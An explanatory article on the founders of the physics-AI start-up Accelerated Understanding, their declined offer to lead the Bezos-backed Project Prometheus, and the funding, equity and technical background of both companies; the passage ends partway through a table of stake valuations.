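# Accelerated Understanding, its founders and the offer from Bezos-backed Project Prometheus

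## The founders, the two companies and the terms needed

Accelerated Understanding Inc is a San Francisco company that builds one AI model for many kinds of physics. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and her husband, the engineer Benedikt Jenik, started it in early 2024. Late that year the investor Vik Bajaj discussed a collaboration with them, and he later offered them leading roles in a new AI company backed by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. They declined and kept building their own company. Bajaj and Bezos went ahead without them. The Bajaj and Bezos company, called Project Prometheus until 2026 and now Prometheus, builds AI tools for engineering and manufacturing. On 25 August 2026 Anandkumar and Jenik launched Accelerated Understanding publicly, with a model that predicts how physical systems change in space and time.

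Much of what is publicly known about the offer comes from one Reuters report, Dastin's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. Dastin used meeting records, a copy of the offer letter and an interview with the two founders. Prometheus declined to comment.

### The people

Anandkumar comes from Mysore in southern India. Her curriculum vitae lists a degree in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (2004) and a doctorate from Cornell University (2009), followed by a year of research at MIT and seven years on the faculty of the University of California, Irvine. From 2016 to 2018 she was a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud computing arm. She has held a chair at Caltech since 2017, and from 2018 to 2023 she was also director and then senior director of AI research at the chip designer Nvidia. She had links to Bezos's circle before Bajaj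 became involved, because she had worked at Amazon and, as Dastin reported, had attended some of the small AI summits that Bezos used to host.

Her early research was mathematical. *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*, her official Caltech biography, mentions tensor methods and the analysis of hard optimisation problems. She is now best known for the neural operator, a neural network that learns a map from one function to another, such as from today's temperature field to tomorrow's. Accounts differ on how much of the credit is hers. Caltech calls her the inventor, and Kumar (2026), in *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list*, writes that she introduced the concept in 2020. Dastin writes that she "helped pioneer" it, which fits the publication record better. The 2021 paper on the best-known version, the Fourier neural operator, has seven authors, with Zongyi Li first and Anandkumar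 last, the position usually given to the senior researcher.

At Nvidia, Anandkumar led a team that looked for new uses of the company's graphics chips in AI. One of its early projects used a neural network to speed up weather prediction. According to Dastin, the results amazed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who presented her work on neural operators at the company's GTC conference in 2021. Anandkumar credits Huang with encouraging her to pursue the idea in the first place. She recalls that when she told him AI could eat the lunch of physics theorists, he answered, "I want it to eat all their lunches."

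The words come from her memory, but what Nvidia published at the time supports her account of the interest. Dastin does not specify which of the company's two 2021 GTC conferences he means, though November's looks more likely. NVIDIA's *A Revolution in the Making* (2021) covered a session Anandkumar gave at the November event, where she described the Fourier neural operator as a step towards a "digital twin" of the Earth, a running simulation of the whole planet. In his keynote at the same event, according to NVIDIA, Huang introduced Modulus, a software framework for training machine-learning models that obey the laws of physics. None of this shows that Huang encouraged her to start a company, and she stayed at Nvidia for about two more years.

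Much less has been published about Jenik. Dastin calls him an AI infrastructure engineer, meaning someone who builds the computing systems on which AI models train and run, and gives no earlier employer. Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, an automated summary of a podcast interview with both founders, describes one problem such an engineer might work on at Accelerated Understanding. A single piece of the company's training data can be too large for one machine's memory, so the company had to develop new software to split it across many machines. Summify credits the company with the solution and does not name Jenik.

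Bajaj is a scientist who has spent his career in biology and health. Tech Times' *Prometheus AI Startup* (2026) describes him as a Stanford scientist. In 2015 he co-founded Verily, the healthcare company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. SiliconANGLE's *Startup co-led by Jeff Bezos raises $6.2B* (2025) reports that he later launched Foresite Labs, which helps new life-science companies get started, and Xaira Therapeutics, which uses AI to find drugs. By November 2025 he had left Foresite Labs to run Prometheus with Bezos as co-chief executives. Prometheus's focus on engineering and manufacturing is fairly far from his earlier work, which may be why the offer letter would have put Anandkumar in charge of the scientific vision.

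### The order of events

The pair founded their company before turning Bezos down, but many retellings reverse the order. In Taiwan, 何's *輝達前研究員Anima Anandkumar 捨棄貝佐斯鉅額投資 投身物理 AI 研發* (2026) says the two refused and "finally chose" to found Accelerated Understanding. It also puts the offer at the end of 2025, a year after the dinner at which the talks began. A mainland Chinese version, 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), contains both orders. It opens with the researchers choosing to start a business after the invitation, but later says they "continue" to develop a company they already have. The headline of a Bosnian report, Oslobođenje's *Bivši kandidati za vođenje Bezosovog AI projekta pokrenuli vlastitu kompaniju* (2026), translates as "Former candidates to lead Bezos's AI project launched their own company", which is true of the public launch but easy to misread as referring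 to the founding.

The mistake is easy to understand. Dastin put the offer in the headline and first sentence of the Reuters story, and only much later, after the dinner, wrote that "the two had already started their company." Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), an October profile based on an interview with Anandkumar, dates the start to early 2024. That is presumably her own date, and it fits both her departure from Nvidia in 2023 and the Reuters account of the dinner.

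In order, then:

- **2021:** Huang presents Anandkumar's work on neural operators at Nvidia's conference (Dastin's account).
- **2023:** Anandkumar leaves Nvidia, by the dates in her curriculum vitae.
- **Early 2024:** she and Jenik start Accelerated Understanding, according to Business Standard.
- **Late 2024:** Bajaj discusses a collaboration with them over dinner in greater Los Angeles. The offer letter follows. Dastin gives no date for the letter, nor for the moment at which they turned it down.
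- **17 November 2025:** the New York Times reveals the existence of Project Prometheus, as SiliconANGLE reported the same day.
- **11 June 2026:** Prometheus announces its Series B, a $12 billion sale of shares, on the date that Tech Times gives. Deutscher (2026), in *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects*, covered it that day, by which time "Project" had gone from the name.
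- **25 August 2026:** Accelerated Understanding launches publicly.

The founders had been running Accelerated Understanding for most of a year when Bajaj took them to dinner, and the jobs they refused were at a company he and Bezos had not yet founded. They were therefore not giving up a fortune for an idea they had yet to try, as the reversed version implies, and they cannot have started their company in reaction to Prometheus. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether Bajaj took anything from those conversations into Prometheus.

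### Equations, solvers and Transformers

Accelerated Understanding wants to replace, or at least speed up, a kind of calculation that engineers have done for decades. Take a metal spoon standing in a cup of hot tea. The temperature differs from one end of the spoon to the other, and at each point it changes as the minutes pass. A partial differential equation connects the two: it relates how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. For heat moving along the spoon, leaving aside what escapes into the air, the equation is

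∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the temperature at position x and time t, and α is how quickly heat spreads through the metal. The left side is how fast a point warms. The right side depends on how the point's temperature compares with that of the points just beside it. If it is colder than their average it warms, if it is hotter it cools, and a larger α makes both happen faster. Partial differential equations also describe air flow, sound and the bending of a beam. Many of them are far harder because several quantities, such as pressure and speed, affect one another.

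A mathematician can write the answer for a simple spoon as a formula, but nobody can do that for a jet engine or a storm. Engineers instead use a numerical solver, a conventional program that computes an approximate solution, usually step by step on a grid. To solve the spoon this way, the program divides it into short segments and stores one temperature for each. Suppose three neighbouring segments are at 80, 40 and 20 degrees. The outer two average 50, so the program moves the middle one part of the way to 50, say half, to 45. It does the same for each of the other segments to complete one small step in time, then repeats the process from the new temperatures. Weather agencies treat boxes of air similarly, with more quantities in each box.

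Finer detail requires much more computation. In the simple scheme just described, a time step must not carry a segment past the average of its neighbours, or errors grow from one step to the next. Halving the length of the segments therefore requires time steps a quarter as long, so the program does eight times the work, with twice as many segments and four times as many steps. For a solid block, where the grid becomes finer in three directions, it does 32 times the work. Better solvers reduce this penalty but don't eliminate it. A trained neural network can help because it can give its answer in one pass instead of thousands of steps. Accelerated Understanding still uses solvers to generate some of its training data, according to Summify.

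Most of today's chatbots use a different design, the Transformer (the T in ChatGPT), which Google researchers invented. A Transformer cuts its input into tokens, typically words or parts of words, and relates them to one another by a calculation called attention. For example, to process "it" in the sentence "Because the piano was too wide for the door, Anna left it outside," the network scores that token against the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights and mixes in information from the other tokens in proportion. A well-trained network will tend to give "piano" more weight than "door". The chatbot uses many layers of these calculations to predict the next token.

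Language and digital pictures come in separate pieces, while temperature and wind are continuous. According to Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*, this creates a mismatch because researchers developed many AI designs for words or a fixed set of pixels, but a weather model has to learn continuous functions, which have a value at every point in space and time.

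A second difficulty is context length, the amount of data a model can handle in one query. A very long contract, for example, can exceed a chatbot's limit, so the model cannot take in the first and last clauses together. Flagship language models can handle about a million tokens, and the company reports testing its physics model with 5 trillion data points. These numbers do not measure the same ability, because a data point on a grid is quite different from a word in a sentence.

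Anandkumar's case against Transformers for physics starts from these sizes. In *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, a Latent Space podcast interview, she says industrial problems have a few hundred grid points in each dimension, and concludes that they need context lengths from hundreds of billions up to a trillion. This is roughly right. A grid with 600 points along each of three directions in space, and 600 moments in time, holds about 130 billion points, and one with 1,000 holds a trillion. With 300 it holds only 8 billion, so her range fits the upper end of "a few hundred", or problems with many quantities at each point. Plain attention compares tokens in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. A trillion tokens would require around a trillion trillion comparisons in every layer, which is why she says in the interview that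 "all of the world's compute will not be enough".

She is right about the plain design, but engineers can greatly reduce the computing it needs by merging neighbouring grid points into a single token or by restricting which tokens the network compares. Both methods often lose some detail. The square law is a good reason to look for another design, but it doesn't prove that no Transformer can do this work.

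### Funding rounds

In a funding round, a young company sells newly created shares to investors. Suppose a café owner and an investor agree that the café is worth $400,000, and the investor puts in $100,000. The café is now worth $500,000, the investor holds 20%, and the owner's share has dropped from 100% to 80%, although the owner has sold nothing. If new investors later buy 20% of the café in the same way, the owner's share falls to 64%. Technology companies usually start with a small seed round, followed by a Series A and then a Series B, which is usually the second large round. Each round reduces existing shareholders' percentages unless a contract protects them. A promised percentage of a new company is therefore hard to value without knowing whether it applies before or after the large rounds.

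## The offer to lead Project Prometheus

Bajaj first approached Anandkumar and Jenik in late 2024, when he discussed a collaboration with them over dinner at an upscale restaurant in greater Los Angeles. Dastin had records of the meeting. Bajaj later discussed an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus" with the couple, and Dastin had a copy of the letter.

The records are good evidence of the dinner and its general subject. Dastin does not describe them further, so they could be anything from a calendar entry to detailed notes, and "collaboration" could have meant jobs, a research partnership or the purchase of the couple's company. The letter is much firmer evidence because it specifies roles and figures, but it was only a proposal. Dastin writes that Anandkumar "could be" the public face of the company and that the pair "could get" a stake, and does not report that anyone signed anything.

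Dastin doesn't give the source of the copy either. The founders gave Reuters an interview ahead of their launch, and the story ran on launch day, when the news that Bezos's future partner had wanted them can only have helped them. That is a reason to be careful about the story's emphasis, but hardly about the terms, which Dastin read in the letter. Prometheus declined to comment, so its side is missing.

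These are the terms, as Dastin reports them:

- **Anandkumar:** public face of the company, member of its board and owner of its scientific vision.
- **Jenik:** board observer.
- **Equity:** a 35% stake for the two of them together.
- **Salary:** a combined $1 million a year, doubling to $2 million after three months of work.
- **Capital for the company:** more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" through Series B, from investors including Bezos.

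Dastin gives no date for the letter, but it probably predates the $6.2 billion in funding that Prometheus had by November 2025, according to WIRED's *Jeff Bezos’ New AI Venture Quietly Acquired an Agentic Computing Startup*. A plan for about $2 billion through Series B would make little sense after that.

### The roles

The "public face" of a company gives talks and interviews, meets customers and, probably most important at a new AI company, persuades other researchers to join. The role is not a legal office, and Prometheus later did without a scientist in it. The company said very little in public until 11 June 2026, when Bezos and Bajaj gave the interview in CNBC's *Transcript* (2026).

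In business, to "own" something often means to be responsible for it. Owning the scientific vision would presumably have let Anandkumar decide what kind of model to build and what data to train it on, unless a superior overruled her. It would not have given her legal ownership of the company's patents or models.

It is unclear who that someone would have been. Dastin writes that Bajaj's side pitched the pair to "lead" the project, but the reported terms include no chief executive title for either of them. She could have led the science while someone else, most obviously Bajaj, ran the company. *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covered the news that Bezos was taking a chief executive's job too, but that came about a year after the dinner.

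Anandkumar's expertise in neural operators helps explain why Bajaj wanted her in particular. In the CNBC interview, he described engineering as a matter of three-dimensional forces and fields and how they change over time, and Bezos talked about simulating all the physics of a product inside a computer. Neural operators learn from this sort of data. Another expert in them, the former Nvidia senior research scientist Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, joined Prometheus early in 2025, as WIRED found from his LinkedIn profile. Anandkumar lists a 2024 review of neural operators on which he is the first author and she is the last. It is unclear whether he filled the role meant for her, because WIRED doesn't describe his job and nobody has reported whether he joined before or after she declined.

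### Board votes and the 35% stake

A company's board hires and fires the chief executive, approves budgets and new share issues, and decides whether to recommend a sale. Each director normally has one vote. Directors also have a right to see the company's books and a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, even when their own interests differ.

A board observer attends meetings, usually receives the same papers as the directors and may speak, but has no vote. The observer's rights come from a contract, which often lets the board exclude the observer when it takes legal advice or discusses a conflict of interest. An observer generally avoids a director's duties and much of the legal risk. Jenik would have known most of what the board knew and could have argued with it, but the couple would have had one vote between them. On a five-person board, that is 20% of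 the votes, well below their share of the equity.

Start-ups usually give an executive hired from outside a few percent of the equity at most, and 35% for two people is closer to what co-founders get. This is the letter's best support for Dastin's word "lead".

With 35% of the ordinary votes, the couple would not have controlled the company. Most American start-ups with outside investors incorporate in Delaware, where a merger, for example, needs the approval of the board and of more than half the voting shares. The couple could neither have pushed a merger through nor blocked one by themselves, though an ally with a little over 15% would have given them a majority. Dastin reports no special rights for anyone, but such rights can change the balance in either direction. Investors often negotiate a veto over a sale or a new share issue, so a fund with 10% can block a deal that a founder with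 35% cannot. Some founders hold special shares with ten votes each. If only the couple had held such shares, their 35% would have carried 84% of the votes.

It is also unclear whether the 35% applied before or after the committed rounds. If those rounds together sold 40% of the company to investors, a 35% stake fixed beforehand would shrink to 21%, and the couple would need allies holding more than 29% to win a vote. If the letter guaranteed 35% after the rounds, other shareholders would have borne all the dilution.

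The other is vesting. Founders and early staff usually earn their shares by staying at the company, commonly for four years. They receive nothing if they leave in the first year, a quarter of their shares at the end of it, and the rest month by month. On this schedule, and ignoring dilution, the couple would have kept about 13% of the company if they had left after 18 months, and none if they had left after 11. Dastin doesn't mention a vesting schedule, but investors putting in $2 billion would probably have wanted one.

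### Salary and committed capital

The salary was for both of them. Three months at the lower rate and nine at the higher would have come to $1.75 million in the first year, or $875,000 each if they split it evenly. The increase after three months looks like the end of a trial period, but those months could equally have been meant to give them time to wind down other work. Dastin doesn't explain the increase or say whether Anandkumar could have kept her chair at Caltech.

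Several retellings get the pay wrong. 何 reports up to $2 million a year for Anandkumar alone, plus a separate generous salary for Jenik. 中财网's *拒绝贝索斯AI项目后 夫妇打造物理世界模型* (2026) puts the sum at several million dollars a year. To Vima gives the right figures but omits that the salary was joint, so a reader could take it as $1 million each. It also calls Anandkumar a former "board director" of Nvidia, which would make the proposed board seat look like a job she had done before. She was senior director of AI research there, an employee's title, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Anima Anandkumar* confirms.

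The $2 billion is more confusing. A start-up normally raises one round, spends the money, and then has to persuade investors again. "Committed rounds" means that investors had promised in advance to fund several rounds, in this case up to and including the Series B. The company would have spent the money on staff, data and computing. Even at the higher rate, the couple's joint annual pay would have been a thousandth of the $2 billion.

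For a research company, this is still a very attractive promise. Bezos told CNBC that computing takes a large share of what Prometheus raises and that building its data sets is also expensive. A chief scientist with $2 billion behind her could plan large training runs years ahead. It is hard to judge how firm the promise was, because investors often release such money in stages and attach conditions, such as reaching a technical goal. Dastin doesn't mention any conditions or say how much would come from Bezos and how much from the other investors.

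NDTV's headline, *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model*, gives the impression that the couple refused billions for themselves, although the text below it is the Reuters story, which states the terms correctly. The headline also attributes all the money to Bezos. 何 confuses two financings and says Bezos personally put more than $2 billion into the Series B that Prometheus closed in June 2026. The $2 billion figure in the letter covered all investors in all rounds through Series B.

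### Bezos's part in the talks

In the documents, Bezos's only connection to the offer is as an investor, although many headlines have the couple turning him down. No known report places him at the dinner or has him discussing the jobs with either of them. Dastin does not say who wrote or signed the letter, only that Bajaj discussed it with the couple.

Bezos was probably involved in the project by then. He told CNBC that he started out with Bajaj in late 2024 as a "founding investor" and later became a chief executive because he was so impressed by what he saw. WIRED reported that Bajaj began working with Bezos in 2025, and noted that the company's founding date was not public. Bezos's date deserves more weight because he had first-hand knowledge, although he was speaking loosely and a year and a half later. If he is right, Project Prometheus may already have existed in some form when Bajaj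 took the couple to dinner, though Dastin writes that Bajaj "would go on to" co-found it.

He might also have spoken to Anandkumar privately, since she knew him from his AI summits, but neither has said so publicly. In the CNBC interview, Bezos and Bajaj did not mention her, Jenik or any earlier search for a scientific leader.

### The refusal

Dastin says of the refusal only that the two "ultimately kept building solo". The word "ultimately" suggests that they took some time to decide. Dastin does not mention a letter of refusal, a counter-offer or any attempt by Bajaj to improve the terms. The detailed offer shows only how much Bajaj wanted the pair, though Sify, which reports the terms correctly, marvels at how close they came to joining.

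It is unclear what the offer would have meant for Accelerated Understanding. WIRED has described two ways Prometheus has worked with the founders of other start-ups. In June 2025 Bajaj hosted another dinner, this time in San Francisco, where the guests included Sherjil Ozair, the founder of General Agents. The next morning Bajaj formed an entity to acquire General Agents, and four days later the two merged. Ozair and several colleagues now work for Prometheus. Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit, two of the Transformer's inventors, are founding advisers to Prometheus but still run their own start-ups.

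A board seat, a salary and responsibility for the science sound more like Ozair's arrangement than the advisers'. Dastin does not report whether the letter required Anandkumar and Jenik to sell or close the company they had already started, which alone might explain why they declined.

No known report gives the founders' own reasons for turning Bajaj down. They spoke to Reuters before the launch, and Dastin's story includes Anandkumar's explanation of why she puts physics at the centre of AI, but neither founder explains the refusal in it. The show notes for Latent Space's interview with Anandkumar and Summify's summary of an interview with both founders do not mention the offer. Neither is a full transcript, so the subject may have come up in the interviews.

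何 interpreted the refusal as a choice between money and scientific foresight, and as a sign of great confidence in neural operators. The confidence is plausible, given how long Anandkumar has worked on them. The choice between money and science is less convincing, because the letter offered her both. She would have set the scientific direction of a company with $2 billion to spend. The couple may also have expected their own company to make them richer, which would be a purely financial reason to turn down the 35% stake, though outsiders could not distinguish it from idealism.

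According to Sify, the founders are betting that the next breakthrough will come from teaching machines about nature instead of human speech. They may well believe this, but it can't explain why they refused this particular offer, because Bajaj appears to believe it too. He told CNBC, "You don't build a bridge or a jet engine through words."

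## How the two companies have been funded

The public first heard of Project Prometheus on 17 November 2025, when, according to Lichtenberg, the New York Times reported that it had $6.2 billion in funding, some of it from Bezos. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the company. The sum was about three times the $2 billion outlined in Bajaj's letter. Seven months later, Prometheus announced a further $12 billion. Accelerated Understanding's budget is not known, even roughly.

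### Prometheus's two rounds

The $6.2 billion was the company's Series A. Bezos was its largest backer, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*. When CNBC's interviewer suggested that he had contributed much of the money, he agreed. No known report gives his exact share or the price investors paid.

*Inside Project Prometheus* (Glover, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting from April 2026 on a $10 billion Series B round at a valuation of $38 billion, with JPMorgan and BlackRock among the investors. By the announcement on 11 June, the round had grown to $12 billion and the valuation to $41 billion. Axios also lists Goldman Sachs, DST Global and Arch Venture Partners as investors, and Bezos told CNBC that he had taken part too. Arch had previously backed Bajaj's drug company, Xaira.

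The two rounds add up to $18.2 billion, but this probably counts some money twice. *估值 410 亿美元，贝佐斯打造「物理世界的 OpenAI」* (宇航猿, 2026) reports that Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion at a Semafor conference in Menlo Park on 17 November 2026. It also says that the $12 billion included some earlier funding arrangements. If so, about $3.7 billion appears in both rounds, and the June announcement added only about $8.3 billion to the publicly known funding.

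That rests on one Chinese-language account of the talk, but it fits the offer letter's mention of "committed rounds" and CNBC's introduction of the company in June as "raising its Series B round to $12 billion", which sounds like adding to a smaller round. If investors had promised part of the $6.2 billion but not yet paid it, Prometheus could have counted that part again when they paid. This is a guess, and the company has not published a breakdown.

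| Date | Funding | Valuation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $6.2 billion | not known | nearly 100 |
| April to May 2026 | $10 billion more under negotiation | $38 billion | about 120 |
| June 2026 | $12 billion Series B | $41 billion | about 150 |
| November 2026 | about $14.5 billion in total | $41 billion | about 250 |

### Staff and acquisitions

The first staff figure comes from the New York Times via SpaceDaily, the second from Glover, the third from Bezos and the last from 宇航猿. Prometheus more than doubled its staff in a year, but it has still raised about $58 million per employee, far more than it could sensibly spend on salaries.

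Many of the AI researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The best-known recruit is probably Kyle Kosic, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, who led the building of its Colossus supercomputer. 宇航猿 reports that he joined in early 2026 to run Prometheus's computing infrastructure. The company has also hired people who have built physical things, including aerospace, chemical and energy engineers, and others from the technology arm of the Red Bull Formula 1 team. Bajaj told CNBC that these engineers teach the researchers which problems matter and how to judge a solution.

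Prometheus's one known acquisition is General Agents, the start-up that Bajaj bought after the San Francisco dinner. Glover and 宇航猿 date the purchase to November 2025, when the news came out, but WIRED had traced the merger to June. General Agents made software that operates a computer on instruction, using what is on the screen. Glover thought this could be useful for robots. It could equally run the design and simulation programs engineers already have, which is closer to what Bezos says Prometheus is building.

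宇航猿 also reports that the company began in 2024 inside Foresite Labs, Bajaj's incubator, and that an early name for it was FL2024-008 Inc. The number appears to mark it as the eighth project that year. If Bajaj registered the company under that name in 2024, it may already have existed as a legal shell when he took Anandkumar and Jenik to dinner, with the founders' jobs still to fill.

### The engineering cycle

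Bezos describes the aim as an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools that would help engineers turn an idea into a manufactured product much faster. His usual example is the jet engine. He told Axios that if an airline asked a manufacturer for the same engine with 10% more thrust, the work could take ten years because the engine is so complex.

A small change to an engine's design takes so long because it usually leads to others. Burning the fuel hotter can give more thrust, but it also brings the turbine blades closer to their limits. The engineers may then need a new alloy or more cooling channels inside each blade, which changes the blade's weight and the stress on the disc that holds it. They have to check each of these changes, and any of them can require another. Bajaj told CNBC that proving a design usually takes years of building prototypes, and that manufacturing then involves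 many hundreds of thousands of processes. Prometheus wants to do as much of this work as possible on computers, so that a failed design uses some computing time but no metal.

Bezos has given several estimates of how much time this would save. He told Axios that the cycle could become ten or more times faster. In an interview for *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026), he imagined ten engineers doing in one year what would take 100 engineers ten years. That is a much bolder claim, because the work falls from 1,000 engineer-years to ten, a hundredfold reduction.

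Even the tenfold version requires improving nearly every stage. Suppose design and simulation take six years of a ten-year engine programme, and physical tests and factory setup take the other four. Software that makes design and simulation ten times faster cuts them to about seven months, but the whole programme still takes 4.6 years. Aviation regulators require physical tests before an engine can carry passengers, and the parts for those tests take time to cast and machine. Prometheus seems to recognise the problem, since it is working on manufacturing processes as well as design.

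In June Bezos would say only that, on the company's internal benchmarks, some simulations ran much faster than with traditional techniques. By November, Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Such A Funny Idea*, he was claiming that Prometheus's tools had designed analogue chips and radios in 12 hours, work that he said would take a team of 10 to 20 people months. 宇航猿 adds valves and puts the human time at six to nine months. Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, is testing the tools on two projects.

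These would be remarkable results, but Prometheus has not published the designs or any measurements of how well they work. A 12-hour design would still be useful if it then needed three months of corrections, but much less so. The company's other story from the conference is weaker evidence. An engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. According to 宇航猿, the system compared several layouts, including one with fixed wings, and chose two rotors turning in opposite directions on the same axis, much like the real helicopter. A machine that nobody had built would have been a better test, because NASA has published a great deal about the helicopter and the system could have learned the answer from its training data.

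Accounts also differ on what kind of AI Prometheus is building. In May Glover wrote that it was building world models, AI models that predict how an environment changes and often learn from images or video, and that these would help run industrial robots. Later that month Bezos said that the company had "nothing to do with robotics" and called its product a very modern version of computer-aided design, as GeekWire (2026) reported. In June he told CNBC that it was also wrong to say the company was building world models. Bezos is well placed to know, but his second denial may be partly about terminology, because a program that simulates the physics of an engine also predicts how something changes. 宇航猿 describes neural networks used in place of numerical solvers and a single model covering several kinds of physics, which is close to what Accelerated Understanding is building.

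### Computing and data

Bezos told CNBC that the rounds are so large because of computing and data. Deutscher writes that Prometheus will reportedly spend most of the $12 billion on computing. The company runs a large cluster of graphics chips and rents capacity from several providers. Bajaj confirmed that one of them is Amazon's cloud arm, so some of the investors' money goes to Amazon, which Bezos chairs. Bajaj described the relationship as "arm's length", meaning that the two companies deal with each other as if they were unconnected.

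Chatbot developers can start with text from the internet, but Prometheus needs data that manufacturers do not publish, such as the temperatures and pressures at which they make turbine blades. Bajaj told Hoffman that the company creates most of its training data itself and gets the rest from other sources, including manufacturers that he and Bezos would not name.

Much of the data comes from simulations, so making it also means buying more computing. To learn how turbine blades behave in general, a neural network needs examples with many shapes, materials and temperatures. If one detailed simulation of a blade cost $100 in computing time, a million would cost $100 million. That would cover only one part of one machine, and training the network would be a further expense.

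Bezos used metal casting to explain why the company can't simply collect data from factories. According to 宇航猿, he told the November conference that foundry workers look for cracks in X-ray images, then use their experience to decide where to add insulation to the mould before trying again. Many traditional plants lack basic digital monitoring, so nobody has recorded what the workers know. Bezos advised manufacturers that do have unusual data not to share it.

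Bajaj's solution is to rely mainly on simulated data, so Prometheus needs less data from manufacturers. This should work well where engineers know the equations and can solve them accurately, but less well for something like the cracks in a casting, which can depend on impurities or small gas bubbles that the simulation leaves out. A neural network trained only on simulations will tend to repeat their mistakes, so Prometheus will still need measurements from real factories, which are probably the hardest data to buy.

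### The fund to buy manufacturers

Owning factories is one way to get data from them. In March 2026 the press reported that Bezos was seeking $100 billion to buy companies in industries such as aerospace and chip manufacturing and apply Prometheus's technology to them. Glover writes that a source quoted by the Financial Times compared the plan to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company. 宇航猿 mentions approaches to sovereign wealth funds in Singapore and the Middle East.

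The $100 billion would be separate from the money Prometheus has raised for itself, and nearly two and a half times the company's valuation. Bezos and Bajaj declined to discuss the fund with Axios. On CNBC the same day, Bezos confirmed a more modest plan, saying "we may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from the technology, and help them improve. He would not say whether Prometheus or a separate vehicle would do the buying. In November he said Prometheus would invest in some of the traditional companies that use its tools. No known report shows that anyone has committed money to a $100 billion fund.

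Buying minority stakes would be cheaper than buying whole companies, and it would avoid a conflict that comes with owning them. Bezos said in November that Prometheus would have to work with thousands of outside businesses. If it owned a valve maker, rival valve makers would have good reason to keep their designs away from its software. With small stakes in several of them, Prometheus would look more like a supplier and less like a competitor, though some would probably still be wary.

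Prometheus has grown since the summer without announcing another funding round. According to 宇航猿, in August 2026 it leased about 9,300 square metres of a former steel site in West Oakland, which it chose for the heavy industrial power supply. At the November conference Bezos laughed off the idea of merging Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin, saying, "I don't see that right now." The company had still not opened its tools to the public.

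### Accelerated Understanding's money

The only public evidence on Accelerated Understanding's finances is a few sentences in Dastin's story. Anandkumar declined to discuss funding but said the company had partnerships with computing providers, which had supplied clusters of hardware to develop and run its AI. She would not name the providers. Dastin asked Nvidia whether it was backing the company and got no reply.

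Nvidia could plausibly be an investor, given Anandkumar's history there and the many AI start-ups it has backed, but this is conjecture. Large companies often ignore questions about their investments, whether or not they have invested. Finding Nvidia chips in the clusters would not prove much either, because most AI companies use them. "Computing providers" could just as well mean cloud companies that bought the chips from Nvidia and rent them out.

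No known press report between the launch and early December 2026 describes a funding round at Accelerated Understanding. The company may still have raised money, since start-ups often don't announce seed rounds. American companies that sell shares privately usually have to file a public notice, called Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. The form lists the amount sold and the company's directors and senior executives, but generally not its investors. Some companies rely on an exemption that doesn't require the form, so a company that hasn't filed one may still have sold shares. Company registers contain even less information about funding. Delaware's, for example, gives a company's date of incorporation but not its shareholders.

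The computing partnerships may have replaced a good deal of fundraising. Suppose a provider normally charges $2 an hour for each AI chip and lets a start-up use 1,000 of them for a year. At the list price, that would cost $17.5 million. The start-up could raise that sum from investors and pay the provider, or the provider could supply the chips in return for something else, such as shares. A provider that took shares would own 10% of the start-up if the two sides valued it at $175 million, including the computing. The founders would give up the same 10% if they raised $17.5 million in cash at that valuation.

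A provider might also accept a share of future revenue, a promise that the start-up will rent from it later, or the publicity of running an unusual model on its machines. Anandkumar has not said which of these, if any, applies. Her partners presumably want something worthwhile in return, because computing is scarce. Bezos told CNBC that "you get it where you can", and a provider that gives a start-up a discount on a cluster is probably turning away a customer who would pay full price.

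Donated or discounted computing suits a physics company better than most. Accelerated Understanding makes some of its training data with numerical solvers, so it can use the computing for both data and training, the two largest expenses that Bezos described at Prometheus.

The computing arrangement doesn't pay the staff. Twenty engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, and the company also needs money for an office, lawyers and any laboratory tests of the model's predictions. Anandkumar still has her post at Caltech, so she may need less of a salary than most founders. Customers may be covering some of the rest. She told Business Standard in October that the company was already working with chip makers, but it is not known how much they pay. The provider also keeps control of the machines. If it ends the arrangement, the start-up will have to find another cluster quickly, possibly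 at full price, whereas a company with cash can compare providers.

### What 35% of Prometheus might be worth

Saying that the couple turned down $14.35 billion, their proposed 35% of a company now worth $41 billion, requires some generous assumptions. The most important is that their stake would still have been 35% after the Series B.

The size of the reduction depends partly on whether the $41 billion valuation includes the money raised in the round. If it does, and all $12 billion was new, the existing shares were worth $29 billion, or 29/41 of the company. A 35% stake would then have shrunk to 24.8%, worth $10.15 billion. If it does not, the company was worth $53 billion after the round, and the stake would have shrunk to 27.1%, worth $14.35 billion.

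Neither Prometheus nor the main reports of the round specify whether the $41 billion valuation includes the new money. It seems more likely that it does. Glover wrote in May that the planned $10 billion round would bring the valuation to $38 billion "when all is said and done", which implies that the $38 billion included the new money. If so, the company was valued at $28 billion before the planned round and $29 billion before the final $12 billion one. After the round, CNBC's interviewer also called Prometheus a $41 billion company "at this point". This evidence isn't conclusive, because journalists often use "valuation" loosely.

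If Prometheus had already counted $3.7 billion of the Series B in the Series A, investors may have bought only $8.3 billion of new shares in June, which would have diluted the couple less. But the 35% may have applied before the Series A, in which case that round diluted the couple too. Nobody has reported how much of the company investors bought in that round, but 20% would be ordinary.

| Assumptions | Couple's stake | Value |
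|---|---|---|
| The letter guaranteed 35% after the Series B; $41 billion includes the new money | 35% | $14.35 billion |
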